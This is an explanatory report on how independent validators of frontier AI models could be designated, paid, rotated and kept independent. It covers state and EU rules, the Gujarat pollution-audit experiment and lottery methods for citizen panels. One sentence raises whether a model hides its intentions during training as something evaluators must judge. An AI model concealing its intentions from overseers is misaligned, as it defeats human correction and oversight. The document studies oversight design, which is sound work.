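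Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a duty that California's laws lack. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the audits go significantly further than the requirements in California and New York.

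Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish it with any permitted redactions and send that version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

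The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, above all that it has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the thresholds in that framework, so it could pass the audit by setting lax ones and following them. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the required outcome, whereas Illinois leaves most of that decision to the company.

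Illinois also has no body that designates auditors. Its law will require developers to hire auditors with demonstrated competence, but the developer decides whom to hire, and the state would have to challenge a poor choice afterwards. California will have a way to qualify validators but will not require developers to use them. An Illinois developer could hire a California IVO, but neither law requires it to.

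Connecticut has enacted a small pilot, HB 5222, that is closer to the original design. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state's Department of Consumer Protection can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can receive "evidentiary support" in civil cases, a limited version of the reward that was controversial in California.

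The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress dating from July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced but not enacted. They also describe a federal discussion draft that would override some state AI laws, so Congress could weaken the state systems before they are fully in operation.

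The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a third approach, in which companies appoint their own outside evaluators and no public authority licenses evaluators for the purpose. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar model they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, although following it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

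| Measure and status | Who is bound | Who designates the validator | How often | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813: enacted, rules due by 1 January 2028 | Validators that want IVO status, but no developer | Government Operations Agency | No compulsory examinations; IVOs report yearly | Audit can serve as evidence in court; IVO can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405: enacted, registration compulsory from 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Nobody; auditors register with the Government Operations Agency | Yearly registration fee | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
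| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Nobody; the developer hires a competent auditor | Yearly | Published report; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| Connecticut HB 5222: enacted as a pilot | Nobody; companies volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | When a company volunteers | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases |
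| FRONTIER AI Act: federal bill | Very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce | Every six months | None unless Congress passes it |
| EU code of practice: voluntary code in use | Companies that sign the safety and security chapter | Nobody; the company appoints the evaluator | As part of assessing a model, with two exceptions | Helps show compliance with the AI Act |

No enacted state law makes a model's release depend on a favourable examination or gives the validator stop authority. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would connect evaluations to government action. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an evaluation would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, before the government could act.

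### The bodies around a validator

A system of private validators needs more than a licensing authority. Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the work so that no institution both makes and checks the rules it applies. Lawmakers would decide which AI systems need an independent examination, and standards organisations would define what validators test against. A designating body would approve validators for particular kinds of work. Approval to examine AI tutors in schools, for example, would not cover examining a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

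The designating body would also review samples of the validators' work, some chosen at random and others because of high stakes or a credible complaint. This review would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of company auditors in the United States. A validator that had drawn unsupported conclusions would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would receive no new assignments until the designating body had reviewed its status.

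The arbitrator would hear disputes about access to evidence, and the second-opinion panel would hear disputes about findings. Regulators and courts would decide what the findings meant for the developer. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from developers and assign the validators.

Much of this structure is missing. Kalkar and colleagues list four kinds of institution that do not exist yet or lack a mandate for this work: the designating body, the fee administrator, organisations that certify individual evaluators, and institutions that establish whether evaluation methods work. California's Government Operations Agency now has a mandate to designate validators, but it still has to write the criteria. SB 813 does not create an arbitrator or a second-opinion panel. The panel would in any case have to wait until there are enough designated validators, because its members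 would be drawn from those that took no part in the original examination.

Early designations will also have to rely on incomplete standards. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the designating body first check what it can, such as expertise and quality management, and require validated methods once they exist. Until then, a designation would be reasonable evidence that a validator is competent but much weaker evidence that its tests measure the right thing.

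Kalkar and colleagues would allow the designating body to sit outside government, where it might avoid political shifts and limits on public salaries. The nonprofit ABET already accredits engineering degrees in the United States. But if a private body had to fill gaps in the standards while also deciding who met them, it could recreate the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark want to remove.

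### Private validators or a state inspectorate

The main alternative to the two-layer design is a state inspectorate, a public body whose own staff examine developers. The United Kingdom moved toward this model in November 2023, when it created what is now the AI Security Institute. Hadfield and Clark note that the British government justified the institute by arguing that states should help test AI systems and answer to the public for the results. But the institute lacks the compulsory powers of an inspectorate, because Britain does not oblige developers to use its evaluation tools or meet the associated standards.

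The best argument for an inspectorate is that the government needs technical expertise under either design. Regulatory markets work most easily when officials can measure the outcome. A bank processes enough transactions to show whether its private regulator is keeping fraud below the limit, but catastrophes are too rare to judge validators this way. If no model has contributed to a biological attack, the validators may have done good work or may have been lucky. Officials would have to judge the validators' methods instead, but the reason for using private validators was that the government lacked much of the knowledge this requires.

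Credit rating agencies show what can happen when the supervisor lacks that knowledge or does not use it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank denied the top rating by one agency could go to another. Many securities based on risky mortgages received top ratings and then lost their value when the housing market collapsed. Official designation did not prevent this, and may have made investors trust the ratings more. A fairer way of choosing and paying validators would address part of the problem, but officials would still have to recognise bad work.

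China offers some evidence that a state can write technical requirements quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe how a state-authorised standards body turned its 2023 rules on generative AI into specific tests. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. They note that nobody knows how these requirements will affect the quality and cost of AI systems. A refusal rate is much easier to measure than a model's capacity for deception, so the example does not show that officials could keep up with the hardest technical questions.

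Supporters of private validators can reply that governments find it difficult to hire and keep experts. Private organisations can pay more, attract investment and try several methods at once, while an inspectorate would be under less pressure to replace a method that had stopped working. Cost is a weaker objection to an inspectorate, because governments can charge the industry. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and the agency still makes the decision.

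A better argument for private validators is that relying on one public body concentrates power. If that body examines every developer, its mistakes affect every examination, and whoever controls its leadership or budget can weaken all the examinations at once. In October 2023 a US executive order required federal agencies to develop guidance and tools for testing advanced AI, and a new administration rescinded it in January 2025. Several validators would be harder to disable together if their methods and sources of income truly differed, but political pressure on the public authority that licenses them could still affect them all.

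The two arguments apply to different kinds of risk. Private validators are better suited to harms that occur often enough for officials to measure, such as discrimination in hiring or errors in medical advice, while the case for an inspectorate is stronger when the harm is rare and catastrophic. Yet under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act, private validators examine catastrophic risks, for which the reasoning behind regulatory markets is weakest.

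A government could use both. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as favourably as IVOs alone for catching real harms, although this measures opinion, not results. In one workable combination, a public laboratory would repeat a sample of the validators' most important tests and could examine a developer directly when findings conflict. The laboratory should be separate from the body that designates validators, which Kalkar and colleagues warn would have a conflict of interest if it also conducted evaluations. It would need fewer staff than a full inspectorate but the same legal right of access to developers.

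## How appointment, payment and rotation protect independence

A public authority can confirm that a validator is competent and still let the developer choose which validator to hire. That gives the validator a reason to be lenient, because the developer will probably rehire it after a mild report and may not after a strict one. Even if nobody offers a bribe or discusses the matter, validators whose earlier reports caused little trouble will get most of the work if each developer prefers them.

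Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a better rating. The crash alone does not prove that the incentive distorted the ratings, because many people with nothing to gain from a high rating also misjudged the housing market. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies that offer more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at the same agency judged securities built from bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business of selling ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the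 agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that having only a few well-known firms does not keep reports reliable unless a regulator is watching. They accept that concentration helps, since such firms might be expected to guard their reputations. The conclusion matters for AI because only a few validators can examine the most advanced models.

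Reforms after each scandal mostly did not change who hired the auditor or rating agency. The auditor Arthur Andersen had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. In 2008 New York's Attorney General got the rating agencies to agree to payment in advance, but the bank still chose the agency. Duflo and colleagues, who had created an exception as an experiment, wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired its auditor directly in every other market they knew of.

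### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes.

Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

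Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new system and left 240 under the old one for comparison. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
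- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings again, without warning and typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

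Backchecks at a sample of the comparison plants showed that auditors under the old system often underreported pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

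Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. They still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the limit for particles, while backchecks found only 14 percent there. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the new system probably did not just attract more honest firms. However, after adjusting for the plants' true pollution, the estimate for these firms is too imprecise to be conclusive.

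Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution did not clearly change. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to about 0.11.

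The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power or water more than 70 percent of the time. It did so in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 50 percent above the limit. An accurate report was therefore far more likely to bring severe punishment for a very dirty plant than for a slightly dirty one.

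The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues report that the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### What carries over to AI

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which parts had an effect. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Pay may have mattered, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their fees. But the researchers introduced that change for all the treated plants at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

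Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part needs the others. If auditors had received higher fees without backchecks, they could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors would have gained from seeming lenient, because plants would still have looked for lenient auditors. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors too little money to take the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is economic theory, not a result of the experiment. A government that copied only the cheapest part for AI could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work.

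Random assignment and central payment would transfer to AI fairly easily. They require a list of qualified validators, a source of money and a law that stops developers from refusing their assigned validator. The difficulty is finding enough validators for the list. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working for 473 plants in the first year. There are few leading AI developers, and for some questions, such as biological weapons, there may be only two or three validators to draw from.

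Backchecks are harder to transfer because they require a quantity that someone else can measure again. A second validator could repeat a sample of the first one's cyberattack tests on the same version of a model, with the same tools and number of attempts, and compare the success rates. It could not use a repeat measurement to check the first validator's judgment that a developer's safety argument was weak. It could review the reasoning and evidence, but two careful, honest reviewers may disagree. Paying validators by how closely they agree with a second reviewer would then encourage them to write what they expect that reviewer to write.

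The effect on pollution may be the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator had the power to close plants, and in the year before the study about 10 percent of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. No US state ties a model's release to an examination in this way, so a more honest report about an AI system might change much less. The regulator also wanted better audits. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from an organisation that funds evaluations of public policy, the regulator approved the reforms under study and had staff on the research team.

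The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. For the same reason, those who do backchecks in AI oversight would also need to be rotated.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would separate payment for AI evaluations from the choice of evaluator. Several of them work at organisations active in AI evaluation that could benefit from such a fund, so the details deserve close scrutiny. No government has adopted the design.

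The money would come from an evaluation fee that developers would be required by law to pay in advance. The fee would depend on the expected workload, including how many model families a company has and how often it changes them. Smaller companies would pay less. As more businesses adopt AI, they would contribute too. The law would also have to settle what happens to unspent money or if the fund runs short.

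A fund administrator would collect the fees and pay the validators. It would sit inside the body that designates validators but be governed separately, without developers or validators taking part. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year. This arrangement saves money, but pressure on the designating body's leadership could affect both how validators are chosen and how they are paid. A completely separate organisation would be safer, if the industry is large enough to pay for it.

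An assignment committee would match validators to examinations. Its members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and stand aside when they have one. Validators would bid by submitting their examination plans. The committee would reject plans with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing before comparing prices, so that a poor examination could not win by being cheap. If several bids were good enough, the committee could rotate the work among the bidders or choose competitively. Developers could object that a validator has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but would have to document the problem.

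Payment would follow three milestones: the end of data collection, delivery of the evidence in a form others can inspect, and the final assessment. The administrator would check that certified evaluators had done the work and had followed their plan or justified any changes, but it would not see the findings. Validators would receive nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more faults.

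The fund would also hold a reserve for retesting, replication and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original validator could block its use. This is the closest the proposal comes to Gujarat's backchecks. Milestones reward a validator for carrying out its plan, even if the plan is unimaginative. In Gujarat, accuracy directly affected the fee, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would let the quality of a validator's past work influence its future assignments. Their approach is slower but better suited to work that has no single correct answer.

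Kalkar and colleagues draw on several precedents, each of which covers only part of the design. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, shows how the levy could work. Public companies and securities brokers must pay it an "accounting support fee" or face legal action. But the fee pays for supervising auditors, and companies still pay for their own audits.

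In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm by an independent expert. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. When the regulator appoints, the firm pays for an examiner it did not choose, and no central fund is needed. This arrangement would be quicker to copy for AI than a full levy, at least for occasional examinations after something has gone wrong. If the developer appoints, the examiner still has an incentive to please the developer, although the regulator at least decides that a review will happen. The Gujarat experiment combined outside assignment with central payment, but the money came from research funds, so it did not test whether an industry would accept a levy.

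In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested a voluntary fund to pay for assessments. Each AI company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors. The fund could start without a new law, and contributions would rise as that spending grew. But a company unhappy with a report could stop paying, so all the assessors would have a reason to keep the largest contributors content, even if no contributor could choose among them.

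### Validators that refuse payment

METR takes no money from AI companies and declines donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, plus a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

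So a validator can fund serious work without a developer's money. It is less clear how many others could do the same, because METR is unusually well known. Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the whole field. They wrote this a year before METR's announcement, but one organisation's success doesn't show that many others would find donors.

METR still depends on developers for access. It discloses that they also give it large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. Investigations that rely on AI agents, like the one into the July 2026 incident, use many tokens, so a developer that stopped providing them could make some projects much more expensive. This dependence gives developers less leverage than a contract would, because METR could buy tokens with its donations.

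Other validators want to be paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should follow the model of larger, well-established industries. The case for payment is good, because if only donors fund examinations, donors decide which risks receive attention, and those who give because they fear a catastrophe will mostly fund the study of catastrophes. A school that wants to know whether an AI tutor works for its pupils may find no validator with the money to look. A levy could fund work according to risk. Until one exists, refusing payment is the better way to avoid conflicts of interest for the few validators that can afford it.

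### Random draws and rotation

A simple example shows how much the method of appointment matters. Suppose that an authority has designated ten validators and that two of them are lenient. A developer that knows which two they are, and can choose, will always get a lenient one. If the authority draws at random, the chance is 2 in 10, or 0.2. If it then draws a different validator for the next term, the chance that both are lenient is

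2/10 × 1/9 = 0.022

or about one in 45.

Small concessions can undo much of this protection. If the developer may reject one validator without giving a reason, it will reject a strict one and draw again, raising its chance of getting a lenient validator from 0.2 to 0.38. With three such rejections, the chance reaches 0.67. Kalkar and colleagues are therefore right to require a documented conflict or gap before a developer can object. A small pool of qualified validators can also weaken the protection. If only three of the ten validators could test for biological weapons, and both lenient ones were among them, a random draw would pick a lenient one two times out of three.

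Rotation does less than the figure of 0.022 suggests. On average, one developer in five has a lenient validator at any given moment, with or without rotation. Rotation only shortens the time a developer keeps the same one. Without it, an unlucky draw could leave a dangerous developer under weak scrutiny for a decade. Rotation usually ends the weak scrutiny after one term and gives the next validator a chance to find what the last one missed. To reduce the number of lenient validators, an authority needs backchecks and the power to remove a designation.

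Rotation also doesn't help much if the developer chooses the replacement. In the example, the developer could keep alternating between the two lenient validators. Gujarat's old system limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, but 29 percent of readings were still false. The experiment didn't test that limit separately, so the limit may have reduced false reporting, but it wasn't enough to prevent it.

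The two main kinds of rotation in financial auditing replace either the lead partner or the whole audit firm. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the lead partner on the audit of a US public company must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. This preserves the firm's knowledge of the client, but the firm still has an interest in keeping that client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory firm rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. The European Union did in Regulation 537/2014, which sets a basic limit of ten years for the audit firm of a listed company, bank or insurer. Member states can allow longer if the company puts the work out to tender or appoints a second firm to audit jointly.

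Research on what happens after a company changes auditors supports both sides of the debate over rotation. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds found that American companies' accounts were of lower quality in an audit firm's first two or three years than in years four to eight, and did not decline after that. But most of these companies had changed firms by choice, and a company that drops its auditor may already have problems. Italy is a better test because it long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) also found lower quality there in the first three years after a change.

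*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) gives more favourable evidence for rotating partners. It examines how often auditors in China made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The increase in the successor's first year looks like fresh scrutiny, while the increase in the departing partner's last year suggests that people work more carefully when they know a colleague will soon review their files.

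All these studies concern financial accounts, whose rules change slowly, so they can only guide the choice for AI. Changing validators could lose more knowledge in AI. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report drew on material from its previous review, which a newcomer would have had to request again. But at the current pace, a ten-year term would cover about sixty model releases, too many for one validator's blind spots to go unchallenged. A term of two or three years looks more reasonable, although nobody has tested any length for AI. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

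Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors who work with a single AI company, citing UK rules for listed companies and the practice of Germany's vehicle inspectors. Because so few validators are available, rotation could start with individuals rather than whole organisations. METR, for example, could replace some of its six employees at Anthropic each year. Those six work apart from their METR colleagues, so new members would need to work alongside current ones for a time. When a whole organisation leaves, its successor could repeat a sample of its most important tests during the handover. The successor would learn the system, and the authority would get a check on the earlier results at little extra cost.

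### Terms for the overseers themselves

The people who designate, assign and pay validators also need protection. Otherwise, a developer that can no longer choose its validator could try to influence the people who do, and a government could change the findings it receives by replacing those people.

Fixed terms help protect independence if they do not all end at once. If all nine members of a committee serve three-year terms that expire together, a hostile appointing authority can replace the whole committee in a day. If three terms expire each year, the authority needs two rounds of appointments to gain a majority, which gives critics time to notice. Staggered terms give no protection if the authority can dismiss members at will. Members should be removable only for cause, meaning a listed reason such as misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest. Someone other than the appointing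 authority should decide whether the reason applies. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, requires separate trustees to consent before a member's contract ends.

Two scientific panels on AI are examples of how governments have written such rules so far. Neither can examine developers on its own authority or stop a release, so they are precedents only for appointment. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks from general-purpose models. The Commission appoints up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests. These rules guard against industry influence better than against the Commission's influence, because members who hope for a second term have a reason not to embarrass the Commission. A single, longer term would remove that reason.

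The UN General Assembly established its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Members serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, so no single office controls the whole process. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The limit on affiliations is useful for any oversight body because it prevents one company, university or funder from supplying a large bloc of members, even if each has good credentials.

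Kalkar and colleagues endorse a recusal rule that would bar evaluators from examining any company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. This works for a specialist who takes part in a few examinations, but it is too weak for someone who oversees the whole industry, since a shareholder in one developer can also gain from a harsh report on its competitor. Permanent members should hold no shares in any leading developer. This will shrink the pool of candidates, because much of the technical talent comes from AI companies and, as Koivula and Tlaie note, former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. People who still hold shares could advise on particular questions without a vote.

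The prospect of a job with a developer can influence an overseer as much as owning its shares. California's AB 1405 bans taking such a job only during the audit, and a cooling-off period would extend the ban for a year or more afterwards. This would be a heavy burden on evaluators, since the developers are also the main employers in their field, and some good candidates would refuse the work. The pooled fund could pay part of their salary during the waiting period. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid validators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they examine. A validator that also sold consulting would have a second reason to keep its client happy, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

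### A shared outlook

Evaluators and developers come from a small, overlapping circle and can share an outlook, a problem that rules on appointment and payment barely address. A validator seldom looks for a fault that both it and the developer consider unlikely, so a shared outlook can produce the same reports as a financial conflict.

Some auditing researchers have long argued that close ties make impartiality psychologically impossible. Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of this argument, and the result was encouraging because auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. But the comparison with AI is limited, because a validator that shares a developer's assumptions believes its own report, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who reported a reading just under the limit without measuring anything knew the number was invented. Paying the validator from a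 different account would not change what it believes, and a backcheck by a validator from the same circle would probably confirm the report.

Random assignment has the same weakness. In the ten-validator example, it protects the public because eight of the validators are strict. If all ten overlook the same risk, neither random assignment nor rotation will produce one that catches it.

Kalkar and colleagues call for research into how political and ideological conflicts affect evaluators. They also object that independent evaluation focuses too much on the largest developers and catastrophic risks, and too little on everyday harms. People who fear catastrophe could reply that this objection reflects an outlook of its own, and that a fund run by their critics might neglect the gravest dangers. An appointment rule can prevent either side from filling all the seats, though it cannot settle the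 dispute. For instance, it can reserve places for different fields and limit how many members share a former employer or main funder.

Validators can also widen their own teams. Kalkar and colleagues want them to include people who know the setting in which an AI system will operate. Gabriella Waters, one of those colleagues, has called for accessibility tests with people with disabilities in the homes, workplaces and public spaces where people use the system. Such testers may notice failures that an engineer from the developer or the validator would not think of. They are less likely to help with questions such as whether a model hides its intentions during training, where almost everyone able to judge the evidence comes from the same small field. For those questions, the best available safeguard is probably a record detailed enough for a sceptic to challenge. The record should connect each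 finding to the evidence and state the value judgements behind it, so that someone with a different outlook can see where they would have decided otherwise.

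## How a citizen panel is drawn by lot

Validators and developers come from the same small circle, and a lottery can find overseers outside it. Organisers already use lotteries to fill citizens' assemblies, panels that spend several days on a public question and then make recommendations. By 2021, more than 40 organisations were running them in over 25 countries (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*). These assemblies are only a precedent for AI oversight, but the same selection methods would work for an AI oversight panel.

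### Invitations and volunteers

Organisers first invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A second lottery then picks the panel from this pool, keeping the panel's make-up close to that of the public. Unlike a court choosing a jury, organisers cannot compel anyone to serve. Usually only 2 to 5 percent of those invited accept, so 20,000 invitations would produce 400 to 1,000 volunteers.

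Who can receive a letter depends on a country's records. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) explain in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* that the Nordic countries can easily give everyone the same chance of receiving one because they have central population registers. Britain and the United States have no such register, so organisers write to random households on postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and households that do not speak English, among others. In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers must ask each one for access. For an assembly on nutrition, organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities and still give every resident an equal chance. Earlier methods could not meet all these conditions, but Gölz and colleagues developed several that can.

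The second lottery cannot make up for a bad list, because it draws only from people who received a letter. Even with a perfect list, the volunteers differ from the public. Graduates and people who care about the topic accept more often than others. For a panel on AI, people who use the technology at work or fear losing their jobs to it may be keener to take part than people who seldom think about it.

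### What quotas can and cannot repair

Organisers correct for these differences with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group, usually by age, sex, education and region, and sometimes by attitude. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a climate panel with 100 seats. If 18 percent of the public is "not very concerned" about climate change but only 5 percent of the volunteers are, a simple lottery would seat about five such people. A quota of 16 to 20 seats would bring their share of the panel close to their share of the public.

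Quotas on single traits do not guarantee the right combinations. A panel could have enough young people and enough people without degrees, but no young people without degrees. Organisers cannot set a quota for every combination, because two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education and ten regions make 240 combinations, far more than a 100-seat panel can represent. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes a compromise in which organisers set quotas for a few important combinations, such as gender and race together, and treat other traits separately.

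Differences that nobody measured are harder to correct. People without degrees who volunteer for a panel on AI may be more confident or more politically active than those who ignore the letter, and an education quota would not show this. A quota for attitudes addresses part of the problem, but organisers need a reliable survey of the public to set it, and volunteers have to answer questions about their views honestly.

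### The fairest lottery within the quotas

Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of a seat, because people from groups that rarely volunteer must be more likely to get one. Suppose six people volunteer for a panel of two. Four have degrees and two do not, and the quota reserves one seat for each group. If each seat is drawn by lot within its group, each volunteer with a degree has a one-in-four chance, and each volunteer without one has a one-in-two chance.

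Without the quota, a simple lottery would give each person a one-in-three chance of being chosen. But 6 of the 15 possible pairs consist of two graduates, so the panel would be all graduates 40 percent of the time. The quota permits only the 8 pairs with one graduate and one non-graduate.

An organiser could toss a coin between Ana with Eva and Ben with Finn. This lottery always meets the quota, but Cleo and Dan have no chance of a seat. The method of Flanigan and colleagues avoids this by finding the lottery that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible. If p(P) is the probability of drawing panel P, then volunteer i's chance of selection is

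π_i = the sum of p(P) over all permitted panels P that include i

and the method chooses the probabilities p(P) so that the smallest π_i is as high as it can be. In the example, the four graduates compete for one seat, so their chances add up to 1 and the smallest cannot exceed 1/4. A lottery with four equally likely pairs achieves this: Ana with Eva, Ben with Finn, Cleo with Eva, and Dan with Finn. Each graduate has a chance of 1/4, and Eva and Finn each have 1/2. If several lotteries have the same smallest chance, the method, called LEXIMIN, picks the one with the highest second-smallest chance, and so on.

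A real pool has too many possible panels to list. The number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few permitted panels and calculates the fairest lottery among them. It then finds the panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and recalculates. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably the fairest possible by this measure.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older method, LEGACY, on data from ten real panels. LEGACY filled seats one at a time and focused on meeting the quotas. For nine of the ten panels, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The lowest chance for any volunteer in that pool was 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN and at most 0.03 percent under LEGACY.

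The people LEGACY left out tended to have several over-represented traits at once. They may also have been more likely to volunteer, but this could not have made up the difference. In a typical case they would have had to accept invitations about 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2 percent or more.

### Bribery and false answers

LEXIMIN makes individual chances fair but does little to control which people serve together. In the lottery with four pairs, Ana can serve with Eva but never with Finn. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes a method called MAXENTROPY, which gives every permitted panel the same probability. MAXENTROPY has the same effect as drawing people at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw meets them all, but it is much faster.

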